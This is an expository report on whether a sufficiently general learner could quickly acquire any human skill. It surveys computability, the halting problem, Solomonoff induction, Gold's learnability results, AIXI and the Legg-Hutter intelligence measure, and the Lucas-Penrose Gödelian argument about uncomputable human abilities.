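# Could a general enough learner quickly acquire any human skill, and what should "sufficiently smart" mean?

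## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, notes that some people use it to mean a system that can do economically valuable work, while others mean one that can learn new things as efficiently as humans do. Many AI forecasts include an argument related to the second meaning, that a sufficiently smart system could quickly learn any human skill that a computer can perform or approximate.

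In this report, a skill is the ability to respond well, by some stated standard, across a range of situations. A learner is any system that uses experience (examples, instruction or practice) to perform better, and a general learner uses the same method for every kind of task.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have both defended a similar view, that the human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this view because people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This objection may not apply to the claim about AI, since the skills humans have fall within that fraction by definition. But Hassabis and Musk's view doesn't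 support the claim either, because "enough time" could be a million years and the forecasters claim that AI would learn quickly.

It helps to break the claim into three statements:

1. Existence: some program can perform the skill to the required standard.
2. Learnability: a general learner can find such a program from the experience available to it.
3. Speed: the learner can do so quickly.

It is easy to show that a program for translating Portuguese into English exists. Suppose each text has at most 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 100 symbols. There are then about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Because that number is finite, there is a finite table with a good English version beside every text that makes sense. A program that looks up its answers in that table translates these texts as well as anyone ever will. Nobody could build the table, since the observable universe has only roughly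 10⁸⁰ atoms, but it exists in the mathematical sense. This is why knowing only that "a computer could do it" gives us so little information about learning.

If the source language instead died out two thousand years ago and left forty short inscriptions, none of them bilingual, the same argument shows that a program that translates it still exists. But a great many incompatible programs fit the inscriptions equally well. Unless a related language helps, even a smarter learner could not tell which program is right, and so could not learn to translate the language.

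A skill can also be learnable, but not quickly. Suppose a learner needs a billion words of parallel text, meaning the same text in both languages, to learn to translate. For Portuguese and English, it may well find them online. For a language with a few thousand speakers and one printed grammar, someone would have to produce them first, which would take one translator working at 2,500 words a day about 1,100 years.

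### Programs and universal machines

The exact notion of a program goes back to Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing compared a person working out a number with a machine that has a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or switches to another condition. The table of these rules is the program. Turing's first example has four rules (print 0 and move right; move right; print 1 and move right; move right and start again), and it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 on alternate squares forever.

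Turing then gave each ingredient of the table a code digit, so that those four rules became a single whole number of 47 digits. This matters because a program written as a string of digits can be the input to another program. Turing used this to design the universal machine, a single machine that reads the description of any other machine from its tape and carries out that machine's steps. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory.

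Universality does not settle whether a machine can quickly learn any human skill. A new laptop with enough memory can run a program for any skill that has one, but someone or something still has to find that program, and being universal does not give a machine a method for finding it. Universal learners do search for programs, but the mathematics that describes them is separate and has its own limits.

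The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently in the mid-1930s, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. It links Turing's formal notion to the everyday idea of a method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), logicians call a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, needs only pencil and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. The main evidence for the thesis is that all attempts to define effective calculation exactly have picked out the same class of functions, despite very different starting points. Turing thought the arguments for the thesis were fundamentally appeals to intuition, and therefore not proofs.

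Church's 1936 thesis does not imply that a computer can do whatever a brain can, though people often cite it for that. The thesis concerns a clerk who calculates by rote, and calming an angry customer is not rote calculation. The philosopher John Searle nevertheless thought it followed trivially from the thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. That conclusion would follow from a claim about physics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry labels the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Brains are finite physical systems, so if this is true, a program exists for every human skill, up to a margin of error. Whether it is true remains an open question, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether some human abilities are not computable at all.

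### The halting problem and two kinds of approximation

A task is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer, and uncomputable otherwise. The standard example of an uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof that the problem is undecidable. The proof assumes that some program H always decides correctly whether a program stops on a given input. A second program, q, takes any program p as its input, uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. If p would stop, q goes into an endless loop; if p would run for ever, q stops at once. When q is run on its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction,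 so H cannot exist. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks tend to credit him with both and he did prove closely related problems undecidable there. Stephen Kleene set out the argument in a 1952 book, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in print in Martin Davis's 1958 book.

The proof rules out only a single program that gives the right answers for the whole infinite family of programs. For any finite list of programs, a table of right answers exists, just as it does for short Portuguese texts.

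There is a weaker alternative to solving the halting problem. Let f(p, t) be 1 if program p has stopped within t steps and 0 otherwise. We can compute f by running p for t steps. As t grows, the value either stays at 0 forever or switches once to 1 and stays there, so in the limit it is the right answer for every p. A task is limit-computable if a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer in this way. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied such procedures, which may change their answer any finite number of times, and observed that we are never sure the current answer is correct, even when it is. A program that has not stopped after a billion steps may be in an endless loop or one step from the end. There is no general rule for how long to wait, because such a rule would solve the halting problem.

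Logicians sometimes describe these tasks as "recursively approximable", a term that can mislead because approximation in the ordinary sense comes with a margin of error. The modern definition of a computable real number, which Hamkins and Nenu also explain, includes such a margin. It requires a program to produce a sequence of fractions in which the nth is within 1/2ⁿ of the true value, so anyone who can accept an error of a thousandth can stop at the tenth. Similarly, a skill is computably approximable if some program performs it to within a stated margin of error.

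The claim about learning needs the notion that allows a margin of error. A client who wants a contract translated into English by Friday can't use a program that will settle on the right translation at some unknown date. But the translation doesn't have to be perfect, since human translators also make mistakes.

A task can be uncomputable in general and still be approximated well on the cases people care about. The halting problem is an example. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software-verification competition, asking whether each program stops on every possible input. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.98 on the programs that stop and 0.97 on those that do not. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The competition's own scoring is harsher, because correctly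 answering "stops" earns two points but wrongly answering it loses 32. When the models abstained unless ten sampled answers agreed, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind one specialised tool.

These numbers are impressive, but the error rates are specific to that collection of programs. About 66 per cent of the programs stop, so always answering "stops" would be right about two thirds of the time. Accuracy fell on longer code, and a validator accepted the supporting proof for only 41 per cent of GPT-5's correct "runs for ever" verdicts. Calling a skill approximable means little until the cases, the tolerated error and what counts as an answer are specified.

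Translation between programming languages is in the same position. Matuschak, in *What's worth learning if we have AGI?*, notes that some kinds of it are impossible in full generality, because the translator would have to recognise which programs finish on every input. He adds that we know of no principled reason why the translation tasks a capable enough AI can do should differ from those humans can do. That seems right to me, because an impossibility proof for the general task counts against the claim only if humans can do the general task, and human programmers cannot.

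### What "quickly" can count

There are at least five ways to measure how quickly a learner acquires a skill. One is the number of examples, such as translated sentences or worked problems, that it needs to reach the standard. A learner that needs few has high sample efficiency. For skills that people learn by doing, the natural unit is the action, such as a move in a game or an attempt at a weld. Employers and forecasters mostly care about calendar time. Engineers count computing, the number of operations the learner carries out. The fifth measure is money, which includes the cost of computing, data, teachers and whatever the learner breaks while it practises.

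A system can learn a skill in little calendar time and still need a lot of experience. A learner that acquires a skill in one day by practising in 10,000 simulated copies of a task has used 27 years of practice. A person who needs a month to learn the same skill takes thirty times as long but uses about a three-hundredth of the experience. This difference may not matter where a good simulator exists. Where none exists, as with handling an angry customer, the learner would need 27 years of practice with real customers.

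The termination experiment has a similar split, but in performance rather than learning. Sultan and colleagues did not tune the models for the task, so the models needed no new training examples, but they did need a lot of computing. The specialised tools worked within 15 minutes of processor time on four cores, while the models' best scores took ten answers per program, generally on more expensive hardware. Sultan and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable on cost.

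A learner may also need few examples because of prior knowledge, meaning anything built in or learned before the task. A Spanish speaker learns Portuguese faster than a Finnish speaker does, but this doesn't show that the Spanish speaker is smarter.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that defining advanced AI by learning has a practical advantage over defining it by performance, because it provides a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. But the metric is clear only after someone has chosen what to count and specified how much prior knowledge the learner may have.

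### Why forecasters care

The claim matters to forecasts because it links the arrival times of different skills. Suppose a job needs twenty skills, and a forecaster gives AI a 90 per cent chance of having each one by a certain year. If the skills arrive independently, the chance that AI has all twenty by then is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If one general learner brings either all of them or none, the chance is 90 per cent. In the second case, a forecaster needs a date for only one capability, because the others follow soon after. Most of the remaining dispute is then over how smart "sufficiently smart" has to be, and forecasters set quite different thresholds.

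In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies this reasoning in reverse. AI companies were then paying suppliers for practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that building in such skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, so it is odd to be enthusiastic about this training while expecting human-like learners soon. The tension is real, but it is weak evidence about when such learners will arrive. A company can sensibly pay for Excel training that earns money this year even if it expects a general learner in three years. It may also hope that practice on enough separate skills will itself produce the general learner, much as training on text gave language models abilities that nobody had programmed one by one.

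## Universal learners and their limits, 1936 to 2007

Turing's universal machine of 1936 can run any program but has no way of finding one. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed getting around this by building a machine with the mind of a child and then teaching it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He guessed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

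A child machine has to find its own rules, and more than one rule usually fits what it has seen. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "add two", which gives 10 as the next number. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) show that it also fits 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, starting at k = 1, which gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer because its rule is simpler. A learner therefore needs a way to choose among the rules that fit its experience, and universality does not supply one.

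### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed using all the rules at once and trusting the short ones more. The learner's experience is a string of 0s and 1s, and its task is to give a probability for the next bit. This is less narrow than it sounds, since we can code texts, pictures and records of games as bits. A rule is a program for some fixed universal machine, and a program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prediction then takes three steps:

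1. Find every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far.
2. Add up the weights of the programs that print 1 next, and separately the weights of those that print 0 next.
3. Divide the first sum by the total. The result is the probability that the next bit is 1.

When the next bit arrives, the programs that got it wrong drop out. Suppose the learner has seen 0101010101 and that only two programs fit, one of 12 bits that alternates forever and one of 30 bits that alternates ten times and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor is almost certain that a 0 comes next. If a 1 comes instead, the shorter program is out and the longer one has all the weight. (In reality infinitely many programs fit any finite string.)

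The method also works when chance is involved, as with a biased coin. The rules are then programs that compute probabilities, and the predictor's probabilities should approach the true ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that bounds the error of such a mixture, measured by log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that actually came, its loss is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 when p = 1 and 1 when p = 1/2. If the true source has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives any data at least w times the probability that the source gives, so its total loss exceeds the source's by at most −log₂ w bits. With w = 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the description length of the source (the length of its shortest program, in bits), the excess is at most K bits, however long the data.

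A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a bound on the probabilities themselves. Let pₜ be the predictor's probability that bit t is 1, let qₜ be the true probability, and let E be the average over everything the source might produce. Then

Σₜ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K

where the sum runs over all future time. For a source with a description length of 1,000 bits the right-hand side is about 347. On average, then, the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 occasions in an infinite future.

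If the source involves no chance, the log loss gives an even simpler bound of K wrong guesses. The predictor loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual bit a probability of a half or less, and its total loss is at most K bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also states this bound. When K is 1,000, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, which is extremely good sample efficiency for a learner that starts with no knowledge of the particular task.

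The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. A very short program can print a billion 0s and then switch to 1s, and no learner could predict the switch from the 0s alone.

The bound also assumes that the source is computable. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), this is a mild assumption, because the computable sources include essentially any conceivable natural environment. The statistician Mark Schervish was less sure, and remarked in 1985 that as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. The assumption barely limits the claim about human skills, which concerns only skills that a computer can perform or approximate.

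No program can carry out this procedure. Its first two steps require knowing which programs will print the observed bits and then a 1. Some programs print part of the string and then keep running without printing more, and deciding whether they will ever print again is a form of the halting problem. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight once it has printed the right bits, so that each sum rises towards its true value. But the prediction is a ratio of two rising sums, which can go up or down, so nobody can tell at any stage how close it is to the true value. Sterkenburg proves that the predictor is only limit-computable.

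### The diagonal argument

In a 1963 critique of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for inductive reasoning, Putnam showed that no computable learner can learn everything.

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. A computable predictor P is a program that takes any finite string of past bits and outputs 0 or 1 as its prediction of the next bit. To build the sequence, we run P on the empty string and write down the opposite of its prediction, then run P on the bits written so far and add the opposite of its new prediction, and so on forever. P is wrong about every bit of this sequence. The sequence is computable because the program that writes it only has to run P and flip each output.

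The rule "guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 on a tie" is an easy case to work through:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence is 101010…, which a small child could continue, and the rule gets every bit of it wrong.

This particular failure is easy to repair. The rule "guess the bit from two places back, and 0 for the first two" makes only one mistake on 101010…, but it is wrong at every step of 11001100…. We could combine the two rules by following whichever has made fewer mistakes so far. The combination is still a computable predictor, so it is also wrong at every step of some sequence, and the same is true of every later repair.

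Letting the predictor make random choices does not help either. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg points out that the next bit of the sequence can always be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then does about as well as tossing a coin, even though the sequence is not random.

The argument also gives a second proof that Solomonoff's predictor is not computable. It learns every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do.

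Solomonoff replied that his predictor could serve as a gold standard, which real systems approximate by limiting how long each program may run. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that any approximation a computer can run fails to learn some computable sequence, because it is itself a computable predictor. Two approximations may also fail on different sequences and keep disagreeing however much data they share, whereas two exact Solomonoff predictors almost surely come to agree.

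Sterkenburg's harsher objection is that, for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits so that the predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The objection applies to several recent papers that explain the success of neural networks by likening them to Solomonoff induction. If every computable predictor is an approximation under some choice of machine and limits, the likeness explains nothing until someone specifies both. Those choices then explain the success, and the universal theory adds little.

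Putnam's argument does not imply that some ordinary human skill must be out of reach. To produce each bit of the sequence that defeats P, whatever generates the sequence has to predict P's guess and then do the opposite. An opponent with a copy of the learner's program could do this in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, but this does not happen in an ordinary skill such as plumbing.

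### Learning in the limit

Since no learner can cover every computable sequence, the next question is which smaller classes a learner can cover. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) supplied the standard definition of success. The learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time and proposes a grammar after each. It identifies the language in the limit if it changes its grammar only finitely many times and ends on a correct one. As with any limit-computable task, the learner and its teacher may never know that the last change has happened.

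Gold proved that a learner that receives only correct sentences cannot identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. Suppose every sentence is a string of the letter a. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner proposes the language whose only sentence is "a". The teacher then adds "aa" and repeats both sentences until the learner proposes the language containing only those two, then adds "aaa", and so on. If the learner never proposes one of these languages, the teacher repeats the same sentences forever, and the learner has failed to identify a finite language. If the learner always proposes the next one, it never settles on a language, so it fails to identify the infinite language that contains every string of a's.

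The result changes if the teacher also provides wrong sentences and labels them as wrong. The learner can then go down a list of grammars and propose the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. This works for any class of languages whose grammars a program can list and check. So whether a skill is learnable depends on the feedback as well as the learner, and even the cleverest learner can't make up for missing labels. Children learn languages even though they hear mostly correct sentences, so either human languages form a much narrower class than the one in Gold's theorem, or children get more information than a bare list of sentences.

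Legg applied a similar standard to sequence prediction. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. Legg found that the shortest predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of at most n bits is itself about n bits long, even with no limit on its computing time, memory or data.

The lower bound follows from the diagonal argument. The sequence that defeats a predictor has a program hardly longer than the predictor, because the program consists of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its answers. If those instructions take 50 bits, a 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a program of about 550 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program up to that length must therefore be longer than 500 bits.

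Legg also constructed a predictor that is only slightly longer than n bits. Almost all of those bits store a number h, which is how many of the programs up to n bits long go on printing forever. The predictor runs all of these programs in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, and ignores the rest. Once the string is long enough, the ignored programs are exactly those that eventually stop printing. The predictor cannot learn h from the sequence, so someone has to build it in, and h amounts to a partial answer to the halting problem.

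Legg also deduced that any consistent formal system has a limit on n, probably around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems, beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns the whole class, even though such predictors exist. He concluded that developing very general predictors would at some point have to become mainly experimental.

Legg's other results greatly weaken this apparent evidence against Turing's hope that a child machine needs little mechanism. A simple predictor can learn some very complicated sequences. The rule "always guess 0" learns any string, however irregular, that is followed by endless 0s. More important, Legg describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit, after some finite stretch at the start, takes fewer than 2ⁿ computing steps to produce. After n bits it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps the ones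 that match the bits so far, and follows the first of these in a fixed order. Only sequences that take even longer to compute demand a complicated predictor, and nobody will ever see many bits of one. Little mechanism is therefore enough if computing time does not matter. After only 100 bits, this predictor needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess.

### Skills with a bounded program

People have finite brains and respond in a limited time. So if a program can match a human skill at all, we can cap the program's length and running time, and the learner only needs to cover every program within those limits.

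Suppose the program has at most L bits, takes at most T steps to respond, and answers yes-or-no questions. There are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ such programs. For each question, the learner runs every remaining program for T steps, discards any that has not answered, and gives the majority's answer. When it is told the right answer, it discards every program that was wrong. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining programs were wrong too, so it discards them. It can therefore make at most L mistakes, however many questions it answers.

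Neither of the earlier obstacles prevents learning here. The halting problem does not arise, because any program that has not answered after T steps is excluded. The sequence that does the opposite of each guess still exists, but it must lie outside the class because it forces more than L mistakes. Computing it requires running the learner, which runs up to 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs for each guess.

So no computable learner can learn every computable skill, but a computable learner can learn every skill that fits within a fixed limit on program length and running time. This settles learnability, the second of the claim's three statements, in principle for those skills, as long as the learner gets reliable feedback.

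It does not support the third statement, about speed. With a cap of only 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the learner starts with about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs to run. The number of mistakes is more reasonable, but still not small. A skill that needs a ten-megabyte program has a cap of 80 million bits, so the learner could make 80 million mistakes, which would take two and a half years at one per second. Any fast learner must skip most of this search, which it can do only by favouring some programs from the start.

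### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Most skills also involve action, which prediction leaves out. A welder's choices affect the weld, and the welder sees only the results of the choices actually made. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to cover action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, acts on an environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI gives every computable environment a starting weight based on its description length, revises the weights based on what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as Solomonoff induction combined with reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards.

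Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. Their informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks an action for every possible history. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the description length of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

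Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of which action has worked best after each observation and trying a random action one time in ten. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from what it did last time. The crude learner cannot exploit this, but a learner that also records its last two actions can, so it ranks higher. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

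The measure is attractive as a standard for "sufficiently smart" because it rewards breadth. It also rewards speed indirectly, because an agent that learns an environment slowly loses reward in the meantime. But it ignores where an ability came from. Leike and Hutter show that a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and then repeating any single action. They count later rewards for less, so a large enough k leaves little to lose. That agent learns nothing, much like the table of Portuguese translations. François Chollet's 2019 measure tries to avoid this by accounting for prior knowledge.

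No one can calculate the score exactly, either, because description length is uncomputable. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter answered that a definition is different from a test, and should capture the concept even if tests can only sample it. That is a fair answer to the complaint about computability, but it doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that the definition gives no score until someone has chosen a universal machine.

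### The choice of reference machine

Description length depends on the machine for which we write the programs, much as the length of a recipe depends on whether "make a béchamel" counts as one step. Legg and Hutter thought this harmless. If a 300-bit program lets a second machine imitate the first, then the shortest description of anything is at most 300 bits longer on the second machine than on the first. Switching to the second machine therefore raises the limit on prediction mistakes by at most 300, but the early guesses can still differ completely. Neth notes that on a contrived machine, ten 0s followed by endless 1s is simpler than endless 0s, so a predictor using this machine may guess 1 after ten 0s.

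Leike and Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, found no such reassurance for agents that act. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, there is an environment that is just like the normal mixture of environments as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. On some universal machines, this environment has a very short program and so a large weight. An AIXI that uses such a machine will stick to the foolish behaviour as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because it would have to depart from the behaviour to do so.

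In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If the chosen behaviour gets every third bit right, AIXI can average one third per bit forever, while random guessing would average a half. They prove that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a different machine. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine under which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

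Most people would agree that these rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say exactly what "natural" means here, so we can't exclude them just by requiring a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a fair average over all universal machines, based on how easily they imitate one another, and proved that no such average exists. Admitting only machines that can imitate some ordinary machine with a short program could still let in rigged ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine rigged so that AIXI departs from a set policy only when it expects a reward below 0.01 needs just seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. We could also require a short program for the ordinary machine to imitate the admitted one, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine.

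*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify the weights. The results on reference machines strengthen that criticism because they show how much depends on whose notion of simplicity we use. Choosing the machine in effect gives the agent prior knowledge. If the rules of chess are short on that machine, the agent will learn chess quickly. Most of the theorems apply over an infinite future, where a few hundred bits of such knowledge make no difference, but those bits can determine whether a learner is quick.

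Making the agent explore is a partial remedy. In 2013 Tor Lattimore described an agent called BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to AIXI's method. Its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine we choose. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to take actions it already expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, because the best possible performance is easy to achieve in a place it can't leave and where its actions hardly matter. In a simulator, such exploration uses only computing time. A learner that has to practise on real patients could not explore like this, so it would need to know a good deal about medicine before it started.

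## Whether some human abilities are uncomputable, 1961 to 2026

Universal learners search for programs, so they cannot learn a skill that no program performs. Since the 1960s some philosophers and scientists have argued that people have such skills. The best-known argument is about mathematics and starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving further sentences, so that a computer can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that contains basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in F". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, and so prove the negation of G(F), which would make F inconsistent. So F does not prove G(F),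 which means G(F) is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine has only finitely many types of operation and built-in assumptions, so some formal system F represents everything it could ever assert about arithmetic.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
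4. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, and so is not that machine.
5. The same goes for every other machine.

If the machine is given G(F) as a new axiom, the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. A machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever also has one, because some finite rule must generate the list. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person beats only one machine at a time, and that another machine could supply the missing answer. Lucas replied that beating one at a time is enough, since anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name a particular machine and stick to it.

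The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using programs in place of formal systems. Feferman restates the theorem behind this version in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*. Let A be a program meant to recognise computations that never end. Suppose A is sound, meaning that it stops on a given program and input only if that program would run forever on that input. As in the proof about the halting problem, we can write a program k that uses A to check whether a given program would run forever on its own text, and that stops if A stops. We then run k on its own text. If A stopped, k would stop too, and A would be wrong. So A never stops, and neither does k. Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore know that k runs forever on its own text, which A cannot establish.

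Penrose calls a statement of the form "this computation never stops" a P-sentence, and G(F) is one. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is another, because it is true exactly when a program searching for a counterexample never stops.

### Consistency, error and self-knowledge

Most of the criticism has been of step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove that conditional too. The person can outdo the machine only by knowing that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs.

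Lucas answered that the second theorem forbids only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, and that a mind can use informal arguments. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But having to assume something is different from seeing that it is true, and informal confidence has failed before with naive set theory, which Lucas himself mentions as deeply embedded in common-sense thinking yet inconsistent.

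Even a consistent reasoner may be unable to take Lucas's step. Feferman, correcting a slip in Penrose's 1994 book, describes a system made of ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if someone adds the true statement that it is consistent. A person who reasoned this way could not take the step because of one false belief, and would never run into a contradiction that exposed it.

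Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so no Gödel sentence is beyond it. Lucas replied that people who notice a contradiction withdraw one half of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. Turing had made a milder version of Putnam's point in 1948, when he wrote that the limit applies to machines only if "one is not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result" (quoted in Copeland, *The Mathematical Objection*).

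Penrose (1996) accepts that mathematicians often make mistakes, but says that they can correct them. He is concerned with what people could establish in principle, and warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. This defence replaces real mathematicians with an ideal one. Penrose concedes that it may seem reasonable to think real mathematicians are computational even if the ideal they strive for is not, though he doubts that computational beings could strive for it. The claim that a general enough learner could acquire any human skill is about real people, so a program that proves theorems as well as the best mathematicians, and is wrong no more often, has their skill.

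Chalmers is willing to grant that people are sound, but he objects that they may not know which formal system, F, they are. Penrose had argued that we could inspect F's axioms and rules one at a time and see that each is valid. But F might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. That simulation has an equivalent list of axioms and rules, but a single rule could be about as complicated as the simulation itself.

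Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, imagines a program that contains a quantum description of every particle in Penrose's brain and calculates how the particles move. A user asks it whether some computation ever ends, and waits for the simulated voice to announce a firm opinion. Penrose could not read this program in his lifetime, let alone check that its opinions are consistent. He might trust it because it copies his brain, but that would be an empirical argument, not a mathematical one.

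Penrose points out that none of his nine commentators disputed his basic conclusion that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm, and Chalmers and Maudlin accept it. The remaining dispute is over whether people might use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose finds this very implausible because answering subtle questions about infinite sets did not help our remote ancestors survive, so natural selection would not have favored an algorithm that could do it. He also argues that engineers who built a robot mathematician would know the procedure that produced it, even if they could not understand the finished robot.

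Neither point is decisive. Natural selection could have favoured a general ability to learn, which people later applied to infinite sets, and such an ability might well be computable. Step 3 requires knowing whether the trained system will assert only truths, and engineers can know every line of the training procedure without knowing this.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not depend on inspecting F. A mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning that F captures every method of proof available to people. She trusts those methods, so she concludes that F is sound, and that so is F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F". G(F′) is therefore true. But she has used only F and the assumption, which together make up F′, and F′ cannot prove G(F′). Penrose concludes that she is not F.

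Chalmers considered this much better than the earlier versions, but he thinks Penrose blames the wrong premise. Any reasoner, computable or not, who is certain of being consistent and can reason about their own beliefs can be led into a contradiction. They can form the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" and work out that believing it would make them inconsistent. Since they are certain that they are consistent, they conclude that they do not believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so now they believe it. The contradiction does not depend on computability, so Chalmers blames the certainty of being consistent. He concludes that we may be sound, but we cannot know it beyond doubt.

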